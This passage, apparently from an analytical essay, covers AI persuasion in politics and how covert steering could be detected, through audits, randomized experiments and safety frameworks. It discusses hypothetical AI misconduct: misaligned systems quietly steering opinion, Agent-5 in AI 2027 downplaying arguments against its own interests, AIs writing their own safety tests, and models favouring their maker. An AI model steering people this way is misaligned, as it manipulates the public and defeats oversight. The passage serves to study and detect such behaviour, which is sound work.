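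A defender of the argument could reply that the AI also foresees the effects of any rule it adopts. If it always lists candidates alphabetically, and knows that this helps Adams, it may have adopted the rule for that reason. The AI can avoid this problem by randomizing the order for each voter, or by letting someone who doesn't know the predictions choose the rule. It could also use whichever format readers understand best, since clarity is a reason to choose a format no matter which candidate gains. The method matters less than whether the AI would have done the same if the format had helped Baker.

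### Cafeterias and default options

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made a similar point about much simpler choices. They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line, and they consider four ways for her to arrange the food. She could put first whatever would make the customers best off, arrange the food at random, try to make the customers as obese as possible, or give them what they would have chosen on their own.

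A cafeteria may not be able to stay neutral by giving people what they would have chosen anyway. If their choices depend on the order in which the food is displayed, there may be no fact about what they would have chosen without an order. Sunstein and Thaler find the same problem in more serious decisions. More workers save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than when they have to sign up. Patients are more likely to agree to an operation after hearing that 90% of people who have it are alive five years later than after hearing that 10% are dead. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that, since some influence is unavoidable, planners should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose something else.

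An AI that answers questions about candidates faces a similar problem, because it has to mention one of them first. The cafeteria is an easier case, since most people agree that fruit is healthier than cake. Nobody can arrange an answer about an election to produce the best result without first deciding who ought to win. Some American states already rotate or randomise the names on their ballots, and random order is a sensible rule for candidates even though Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would want it in a cafeteria. Their argument also applies best to people without firm preferences, so an answer's wording should have less effect on a committed party supporter than on an undecided voter.

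The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch accept that shaping choices is permissible when it can't be avoided. In a passage that Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they add that deliberately shaping people's choices still "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if those choices would have been just as flawed without it. Their example is a hypothetical subliminal message that makes television viewers brush their teeth, which they suggest could threaten liberty more than a fine for not wearing a seat belt. A viewer can't weigh a message he doesn't know he has seen, whereas a driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine knows what she is doing and why.

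Hausman and Welch also reply, in effect, to the argument about the perfect predictor. They admit that even an honest speaker may succeed because of a warm smile or an air of authority, but they still see a large difference between trying to persuade people with facts and valid arguments and trying to exploit their inattention. An AI could therefore have an honest aim even if every answer it gave influenced people.

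Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, disagrees with them about deliberate influence. She argues that people who can't avoid contributing to others' choices may consider which choices they contribute to, because this is often within their legitimate sphere of control. That seems right for a shopkeeper who moves the cigarettes out of sight, since it is his shop and customers can go elsewhere. It is much less convincing for a committee that controls the only AI of its kind, because the result of an election isn't within its legitimate control.

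### The cost of withholding advice

A strict rule against influencing politics would also stop an AI from giving advice that could save lives. Carl Shulman, whose ideas Barnes drew on, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that honest, trusted AI advisers might have helped the world avoid most of the damage from COVID-19. The pandemic cost over $10 trillion, so he thinks it would have been worth spending $100 billion a year to prevent it, and advisers could have made that case beforehand.

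When the first Covid-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan, local officials may have wanted to play down the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI adviser could have warned China's leaders how badly the outbreak might damage them. It could also have given the local officials some protection, because they could say they had followed advice that everyone trusted. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other tests for the virus while its own faulty test was delayed. An AI adviser could have told the President to overrule the agency.

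Shulman thinks vaccines could have arrived months earlier if governments had quickly approved challenge trials, which deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. He says European governments lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over vaccine prices. If the public could also see the AI's advice, a politician who followed it would be safer from blame, and one who ignored it would look worse if things went wrong.

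Suppose such advisers had only a 10% chance of reducing the damage by 10%. With $10 trillion in damage, their advice would still have been worth $100 billion on average, not counting the millions of deaths.

The host, Rob Wiblin, puts several objections to Shulman. Some questions about society may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Many people might distrust an AI even if its record were excellent. Politics is also a contest, so in 2020 the Democrats could have asked their own AI advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman answers the first objection by saying that some people already forecast such things better than others, and that the people who understood vaccines best were more likely to think they could arrive quickly. He also sees a problem with trust, because people would have reason to doubt ChatGPT if it recommended a regulation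 that favoured its maker.

Shulman has the benefit of hindsight, and advice alone might not have overcome officials' other reasons for delay. But his example shows that advice on governing can't be cleanly separated from campaign advice. His imagined adviser persuades the President partly by explaining that a faster vaccine would help him win re-election. Pfizer announced its first large trial results on 9 November 2020, six days after the vote. Advice that brought the announcement forward by two weeks might have helped Donald Trump, and withholding it would have helped Joe Biden and delayed the vaccine.

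The committee in *AI 2027* faces the same difficulty when it argues about whether the government may ask which policies people want. Refusing to write a candidate's attack ads does the public little harm, but refusing to say how to get a vaccine sooner could lead to thousands of deaths. An AI would need a much better reason for the second refusal than staying out of the election.

### When public opinion becomes something to choose

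Politicians usually have to accept most of public opinion as they find it, because changing it is slow and expensive. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses an economic model to study what they would do if AI made persuasion cheap. Public opinion would then become closer to "a choice variable for elites".

In the model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies, such as a higher or a lower tax, and events can change which one it wants. It needs the support of half the public to enact its policy. Shifting opinion costs money, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. If the elite cares only about the present, it moves opinion just far enough to reach 50% support, but only if this costs less than the policy is worth to it. If opinion already favours its policy, it does nothing.

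Suppose the policy is worth 1 unit to the elite, and shifting a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². If 65% of people oppose the policy, the elite has to shift 15% of the public. This costs 25 × 0.15², or about 0.56, which is less than the policy is worth, so the elite does it. If 75% oppose the policy, the cost is about 1.56, so the elite doesn't try. The largest majority it would overturn is 70%. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion by three-quarters, that limit rises to 90%.

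An elite that looks ahead has a reason to keep opinion close to an even split, because it may want the other policy next year and would then have to persuade fewer people to get it. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from 50%, and that cheaper persuasion makes it move opinion towards 50% faster. He calls this polarization, meaning only that people are evenly divided, not that they hate each other.

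Rival elites that take turns in power have a reason to do the opposite, because the next government can reverse a policy at almost no cost if opinion is evenly split. The current government may therefore try to build a majority too large for its rival to overturn. In the example, this takes a majority of just over 70% before AI cuts the cost of persuasion and just over 90% afterwards. If the cost fell below 4*x*², even unanimous opinion would be worth overturning. In Kunievsky's simulations, opinion moves back towards an even split when the cost is this low.

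In this model, the elite leaves public opinion alone when that opinion already suits it or would cost too much to change, and neither reason is a sign of restraint. A government that owns a very persuasive AI and never uses it may be satisfied with what the public already thinks. Similarly, committee members who support the challengers need only vote to refuse everyone.

The model is theoretical, and its assumptions make persuasion look easier than it is. The elite knows exactly what each shift in opinion will cost, and the public never becomes suspicious. A party out of power can't persuade anyone until its turn comes, whereas real oppositions campaign all the time. AI may also lower the cost of persuasion less than it lowers the cost of writing messages. Zhongren Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that AI makes persuading a voter only a quarter to a half cheaper, and Kalla's hidden arguments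 cost almost nothing to write but barely changed anyone's views.

### Suppliers decide what a model will argue for

The committee in *AI 2027* controls a single AI, whereas several companies now sell persuasive models and each decides what its own models will do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. A campaign with that access could beat one with a stronger case or more talented advocates.

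A supplier can decide who has access to its model, and also which positions the model will argue for and how well. Suppose two campaigns in a referendum on rent control use the same model, which argues for rent control without caveats but adds them when it argues against. If it moves people 13 points toward rent control and only 9 points away from it, supporters have a 4-point advantage even though both sides have equal access. A slant that the model shows without being prompted could have this effect even if nobody at the company chose it.

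Some refusals are easy to defend. Few people would want OpenAI to make GPT-5.2 promote conspiracy theories for the sake of balance. But the kind of training that makes a model refuse to do that could also make it refuse to argue for leaving a trade agreement. Users would see a polite refusal in both cases, and the company would decide which views were beyond debate.

A company could avoid choosing between positions by refusing all requests for political persuasion, but it would still have to decide what counts as political. An argument for eating less meat might be dietary advice or part of a campaign against farm subsidies. A broad ban would also hurt small groups more than rich ones, which can afford consultants. Some campaigns would switch to another supplier or run a freely available model themselves, so one company's refusal would matter most if its model were far better than the others.

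The slowdown ending of AI 2027 illustrates how much an AI supplier could achieve by withholding answers. By 2029, most people in the scenario have a superintelligent adviser on their phones that does its best to answer honestly "except on certain topics". Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that cheap and honest AI would normally help people find out who really runs their country, but the committee controlling the AIs could prevent this by giving the public only AIs that hid the extent of its power. They count that as subverting democracy, even if elections continue.

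Even a supplier that behaves well can still change its mind. Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* describes a related objection to governments that subtly influence choices. Critics argue that citizens have trouble noticing such influence, and so have trouble controlling it democratically, which gives the government more unchecked power over them. If this is right, a promise not to use a persuasive AI solves only part of the problem, because the public still depends on the people who made the promise to keep it.

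### The case for abstaining

A refusal is easier to check than equal treatment. If a company says its model won't write campaign speeches for anyone, journalists and both parties can test the claim by asking for one. If the company says its model gives both parties equally good advice, checking that means comparing thousands of private answers about different candidates with different problems. A small difference in quality could decide a close election, and neither party would see what the other had received.

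Abstaining also leaves more options open. A committee that refuses both parties access in March can still grant it in June, but once it has granted access, it can't undo what the parties have learned or what voters have heard. This advantage is limited because refusing can also have permanent effects. An election won't be rerun because the committee regrets its refusal, and medical advice can come too late to save someone's life.

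The most important argument for abstaining is that it leaves people to do their own reasoning. The challengers' 3-point lead in the example isn't especially fair, since it may come from richer donors. But the people who produced it used methods that the incumbents understand and can copy, and the incumbents can try to hire the same staff. If one AI wrote both campaigns, the parties would have equal resources, but voters would be choosing between two messages from the same source, and any blind spot the AI had would probably affect both.

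Abstaining is also safer if the AI might be misaligned. Suppose a misaligned AI's political advice would do 50 times as much harm as a trustworthy AI's advice would do good. The expected harm of using the AI's advice then outweighs the expected benefit if there is more than about a 2% chance that it is misaligned. In the slowdown ending, AIs wrote most of the tests that are supposed to show Safer-4 is safe, so it would be hard to be 98% sure that it is.

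These arguments work better against campaigning than against answering questions. A voter who asks an AI what a candidate's tax plan would cost has chosen the subject and can compare the answer with others. If an AI contacts her to change her vote, it has chosen both the subject and the conclusion. A rule could allow AI to answer voters' questions but forbid it from contacting them to change their votes, although the wording of its answers would still have some influence.

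In 2029 some people in the scenario propose asking the latest AI, Safer-∞, to help decide what humanity should do next. Others object that it could persuade people of its own vision so easily that it would in effect be making the decision. The first group asks what the point of a superintelligence is if nobody can consult it about the most important problems. A compromise would be to ask it what each option would probably lead to, but not which one to choose. That would give it less room to steer people, though its forecasts could still influence what they do.

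## How steering could be detected

A company that promises not to steer the public could break its promise in millions of private conversations. Asking users what they have noticed is a weak check, because they notice little. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people rarely spotted the manipulative turns in a conversation, and *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites a study whose participants mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary help. The people who talked to the AI in the debater contest also barely noticed false claims.

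Users sometimes notice a problem themselves. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) recalls that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after many users complained that it had become too flattering. Gushing praise is obvious within one conversation, but a slight political lean is not, because each answer looks reasonable by itself. To find such a lean, researchers have to test the model before release, compare its answers to many questions, track its users' opinions, or study public debate.

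### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it for manipulation by paying people to talk to it. Google DeepMind (2026) measures efficacy, meaning whether the model changes what people believe or do, and propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics. It tests the model with and without explicit instructions to manipulate people, and compares the results with those of a group that doesn't talk to an AI. It measures efficacy and propensity separately because a model that uses manipulative tactics more often, such as trying to make people feel guilty, may not be better at influencing them.

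Tests on simulated people are cheaper than tests on real people. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), an AI tries to persuade language models that play people with detailed life histories. A developer could run such a test on every new version overnight, but it shows only how a language model predicts a person would respond. The persuader also must keep each message under 100 words and may not invent studies or statistics. These rules may hide much of what a model can do, since the AI's lead over the champion debaters disappeared when researchers shortened and slowed its replies.

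AI can shift people's opinions even when nobody has told it to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested voice chatbots that had different stances on an issue but no explicit instructions to persuade. Compared with a control group, they moved people by 0.96 points in one direction and 0.38 in the other on a scale from −5 to 5. A developer that tested its model only with instructions to persuade would miss this effect.

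Tests before release would identify a model that is unusually good at changing strangers' minds. But they wouldn't measure how well an assistant can persuade someone who has come to trust it over two years, and they can't show what instructions the company will give the model later.

### What developers and the EU do about the results

Developers' safety frameworks set out which test results require them to act. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and told Axios that its new tests for this included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still labels the threshold "exploratory". A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that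 could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google must then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve any public release.

The April version also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, with one for weapons and one for misalignment but none for manipulation. Google recommends only moderate security for a highly manipulative model, arguing that the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable if people notice the harm while it is still small, but they are less likely to notice a slight bias than a large amount of propaganda.

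Google treats manipulation as misuse, mainly by outsiders. Its safeguards against misuse apply to models it releases, not to those it uses internally, and it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against its own staff. The threshold would therefore do little to stop a chief executive like the one in Kastner's scenario. Google may also accept more risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This makes sense for one company, but if every company does the same, they could all release highly manipulative models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, adds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

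In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a risk category. Persuasion was one of four risks tracked in OpenAI's first framework, which defined the highest level of persuasion risk as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The framework now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

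OpenAI does not say which of these criteria persuasion fails. It is likely the last, because a gradual change in public opinion isn't immediate and voters can in principle change their minds back. But the same reasoning would have excluded almost every step of Agent-5's rise in *AI 2027*, since people could have reversed each step until it was too late to reverse any.

OpenAI now relies on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its rules for how models behave, and its investigations of misuse. These can catch a customer such as Dark Clark, but they don't measure how persuasive a new model is. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond too, but argues that this doesn't excuse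 OpenAI from tracking the risk. He is right at least that OpenAI should track it, because society can't prepare for a capability that nobody has measured.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement followed concerns about cyberattacks, so it gives little reason to expect that the framework will cover persuasion again.

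Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban suits cases with an identifiable victim, such as a chatbot that frightens someone into emptying a bank account. It would be hard to apply to a bias that slightly shifts the opinions of each of 50 million people, because a regulator would have to show what they would otherwise have decided and that the difference amounted to significant harm.

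The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, may matter more. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must assess this risk in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models in August 2026.

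### Matched questions

Once a model is public, anyone can audit it by asking the same question many times and changing one detail, such as the user's politics, the user's country or the company that made the model. If the answers change when they shouldn't, the auditor has found a bias that no single conversation would reveal.

Auditors could test one of OpenAI's published rules in this way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, already promised that the company would not allow them to be used for manipulation at scale. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In one of the new examples, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also by Mowshowitz, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should describe the decision and what each side thinks of it, without quietly adopting a Democratic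 view. An auditor could ask the question from accounts where the user had mentioned being a Democrat, a Republican or neither. Current models may well fail this test, since OpenAI admits that they do not yet fully reflect the new rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The accounts used in an audit need a history because models adapt to their users. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a finding that once a model has inferred someone's politics, it keeps adjusting its vocabulary and framing to match, even on unrelated topics. In another study they cite, models became less accurate when users seemed to believe misinformation. An audit that used only new accounts would miss both effects.

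Omitted arguments are harder to find than slanted words, because the auditor needs to know what is missing. One method is to have experts with different views list the main arguments on each issue, then count how many the AI mentions. Suppose it leaves out 20% of arguments in general, but 30% of those for limiting the power of AI. An auditor would need about 290 arguments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In *AI 2027*, the few officials who suspect that Agent-5 plays down arguments against its interests can't prove it, partly because each of them sees only their own conversations. Pooling a few hundred conversations might have given them enough evidence to make a case.

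An auditor can also test whether a model's slant favours the company that made it. Suppose companies A and B have had similar safety scandals, and a panel rates how favourably three models describe each company, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Description of A's scandal | Description of B's scandal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by A | 62 | 50 | 12 points towards A |
| Made by B | 54 | 58 | 4 points towards B |
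| Made by neither | 55 | 54 | 1 point towards A |

A's model is 12 points more favourable to A than to B. A may have behaved slightly better, since the third model also favours A by 1 point. Relative to that model, A's model favours A by 11 points and B's model favours B by 5.

Comparing models from different companies doesn't reveal steering when all the models have the same interest. For example, a misaligned model from any company might favour the same answer on whether governments should trust AI with more decisions. An auditor would have to compare the models' answers with those of human experts instead.

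### Reading real conversations

Only real conversations can show which subjects an assistant raises on its own, or how it talks to someone who has confided in it for a year. Audits with invented users can't show either, and the company that runs the assistant usually holds the records of real conversations.

Giving researchers access to chatbot logs would help them detect steering, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and details that are specific enough can identify them even after their names are removed. A government with access could look for everyone who had asked how to organise a strike. People who knew this might stop asking, which would also affect politics.

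A safer arrangement would leave the logs with the company and let researchers ask only for totals, such as how often the assistant mentioned a given argument when users asked about rent control. The company can also add random noise to each total so that the result barely depends on any one person, a method called differential privacy. If each person counts at most once, a fairly strict version adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people. This noise hardly affects a total of 30,000, but it would hide steering aimed only at the ten members of a committee.

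This arrangement depends on the company counting honestly. Users could also donate copies of their own conversations, which researchers could use to check the totals. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and many would leave out their most private conversations, where trust in the assistant may be greatest.

### Random comparison groups

Even a clear lean in an AI's answers may not change anyone's mind. To measure its effect, researchers can randomly assign some people to use a different model or none, and survey everyone's opinions for months. This could detect influence that nobody intended and no auditor thought to look for, provided the surveys cover the affected issues.

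Small effects are difficult to detect because they require large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations (SD) at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*², or 15.7/*d*², people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 2 is needed because both groups' averages are uncertain. Kalla's eight-week experiment found effects of 0.36 SD for one open conversation and 0.034 SD for the hidden arguments. Detecting the first effect requires about 120 people per group, and detecting the second requires about 13,600.

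Asking for people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can then adjust for initial differences between them. *The AI's Poker Face* makes this adjustment. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − *r*².

| Effect to detect | People per group, without adjustment | People per group, if *r* is 0.8 |
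|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 120 | 44 |
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 140 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 4,900 |

Testing for an effect of 0.20 SD is cheap. Paying 780 people £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost about £3,100, so cost is not a good reason to release a new model without testing its persuasiveness. Detecting the weak effect of everyday use is expensive, and several practical problems add to the cost.

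People don't always use what researchers assign them. If 10% of the group assigned the AI never open it and 30% of the other group use it anyway, the measured effect shrinks to 60% of its true size. Each group then needs about 37,700 people to detect an effect of 0.034 SD without adjustment. People also talk to each other, so the AI may influence the comparison group through their friends. Researchers could assign whole towns instead of individuals, but people in the same town tend to think alike. If 1% of the variation in opinion is between towns and researchers survey 500 people in each, they need about six times as many people as when assigning individuals.

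Testing more issues also requires a larger sample. A researcher who tests 200 issues at the 5% significance level should expect about ten false alarms even if the AI has no effect on any of them. Setting a stricter level to prevent this raises the required sample from 13,600 to about 35,000 per group.

A company with 50 million users could reach these sample sizes more easily than a university could. If it randomly split 1% of its users into two equal experimental groups and 5% of each group answered a survey, each group would have 12,500 respondents, enough to detect an effect of about 0.035 SD. The main worry would be that the model had affected who answered the survey.

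A company might also run a small study, find no effect and announce that its model doesn't steer anyone. To support that claim, it would have to say in advance what effect it considers too small to matter, then show that the true effect is smaller. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* planned a test of this kind before collecting data. It estimated that the study had an 89.4% chance of confirming that an effect was negligible if the true effect was zero.

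An experiment that compares average opinions would miss an AI that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right, though measuring the spread of opinions would reveal it. The experiment would also miss an AI that steered a few officials, because surveys include too few officials to detect the effect.

### Coordinated accounts and false alarms

In public debate, investigators look for accounts that behave as though one person or system controls them. The accounts may have appeared in the same week, post at the same hours, share the same links within minutes, or mostly reply to each other. Copied text is a weaker sign than it was, because language models can give each fake account a different style. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also note that people who use the same model tend to produce similar arguments in similar words, so 500 similar letters to a council might come from a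 fake campaign or from 500 residents who use the same assistant.

False alarms are a serious problem because most accounts are real. Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which 1% are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 2% of real accounts. It will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts will be real. If the site flags only accounts that also fail a second, independent test with the same error rates, it will flag 8,100 fake accounts and about 400 real ones.

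But signs of coordination are rarely independent of one another, because a real group can produce several at once. Members of a union may join a site in the same week, share the same links and support each other's posts because an organiser asked them to. A site that banned them as bots would silence a real movement, which the government might want.

Investigators often need other evidence, such as the unusual data traffic that alerted AISI to its agent. Reddit's moderators knew of the Zurich accounts only because the researchers told them, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) could analyse how those accounts argued because their comments later became available. A secret operator is unlikely to disclose its accounts or make their comments available.

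Surveys could detect fake agreement without identifying any accounts. *Artificial Influence* notes that people often misjudge how common a view is and tend to conform to what they think others believe. Pollsters could ask people whether they support a policy and what share of the country they think supports it. If support stays at 30% while the average guess rises from 35% to 55% in three months, something has made support look much larger than it is. The cause could be a swarm or a few loud celebrities, so investigators could use the survey only to decide where to look.

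### When good advice changes minds

All these methods can also flag an AI that is only giving good advice. If a doctor persuades half her patients to stop smoking, a survey would show a large change of opinion in the direction she wanted, but nobody would think she had done anything wrong.

The size of a change in belief doesn't help researchers tell whether an AI was trying to persuade people or only inform them. *Just the Facts* compared an AI told to talk people out of conspiracy theories with one that only provided relevant facts and counterarguments. The facts-only AI lowered belief by 11.6 points, and the estimated difference between the two AIs was about half a point, with plausible values from −3.7 to 4.9.

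A better test is whether the advice follows the evidence. Suppose a mayor asks an AI whether to make her city's trial charge for drivers permanent. Testers could give the AI two versions of the trial's results, one in which traffic fell by 20% and one in which it fell by 2%. An honest adviser should favour the charge more in the first case. The testers could then keep the results the same and change which company would profit from running the charge, the AI's maker or a rival. An honest adviser might mention the conflict of interest, but its recommendation should not change.

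A clever AI adviser that was steering a mayor would still respond to strong evidence, since nobody would trust it otherwise. Testers should therefore find out how much evidence it needs before it changes its recommendation. Suppose the mayor is considering a congestion charge. If the adviser supports the charge after a 5% cut in traffic when its maker would profit, but demands a 15% cut when a rival would, it is applying a lower standard to its maker.

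This test works best for questions of fact. Two honest advisers could read the same file and disagree because one cares more about clean air and the other about the cost to poorer drivers. An AI that consistently favoured clean air would move every city in the same direction without misreading any evidence. Whether that counts as a slant depends on whose values the AI should use, and experiments can't settle that question.

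### When everyone uses the same systems

Measuring influence requires a comparison. The persuasion researcher Ben Tappin makes the point in the title of an essay, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, that whether chatbots are harmful or beneficial depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without a chatbot, one voter might have read a careful newspaper, another might have asked an angry relative, and a third might not have thought about the subject. The same chatbot conversation could leave the first voter worse informed than they would otherwise have been, and the second better informed.

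Comparing the views of people who use AI with the views of people who don't gets harder as more people use it. The few who avoid it will probably be unusual, and they will still read articles written with it and talk to friends who use it. Researchers could pay a random group to stop using it for a month, but this would measure the effect of stopping, which may be very small even if an assistant has shaped someone's views for five years.

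Comparing users of different models also misses any lean that the models share. Suppose every model on the market leans the same way by about 10 points, with differences of a point or two between models. An experiment that randomly assigns people to two of the models can detect the small difference between them, but not the shared lean, because it affects both groups. *IssueBench* found that models from different companies mostly lean the same way, so this is a realistic worry. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that public agreement might then come from the models' shared defaults instead of shared evidence, and that this would be hard to detect.

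Researchers can't rerun a real country's last ten years without AI, but they can remove the AI from a simulation. *Artificial Influence* describes work at Berkeley in which researchers simulated the users of a recommendation system and found that the users' preferences could shift differently than they would have "naturally". But the researchers had to decide what counted as a natural shift when they built the simulation.

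Researchers can still preserve some comparisons if they start early. They could survey people in places where few use AI yet, then ask the same people the same questions as use spreads. Companies could release each new model to randomly chosen regions a few months before the rest, so that researchers could measure how much that model changed opinion. If ten models in a row each moved opinion by 0.034 SD in the same direction and the effects didn't fade, the total would be 0.34 SD, almost as much as Kalla's open conversation. But each release would need its own large experiment, and the comparison would end as soon as everyone had the new model.

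Companies could also keep an old model running for a random group of users and compare their opinions with those of people using the new one. The old model would gradually become less useful because it would know nothing about recent events. Its users would also still live among users of the new model, so if the two groups' opinions did not differ, researchers could not tell whether the new model had no influence or had influenced both groups.
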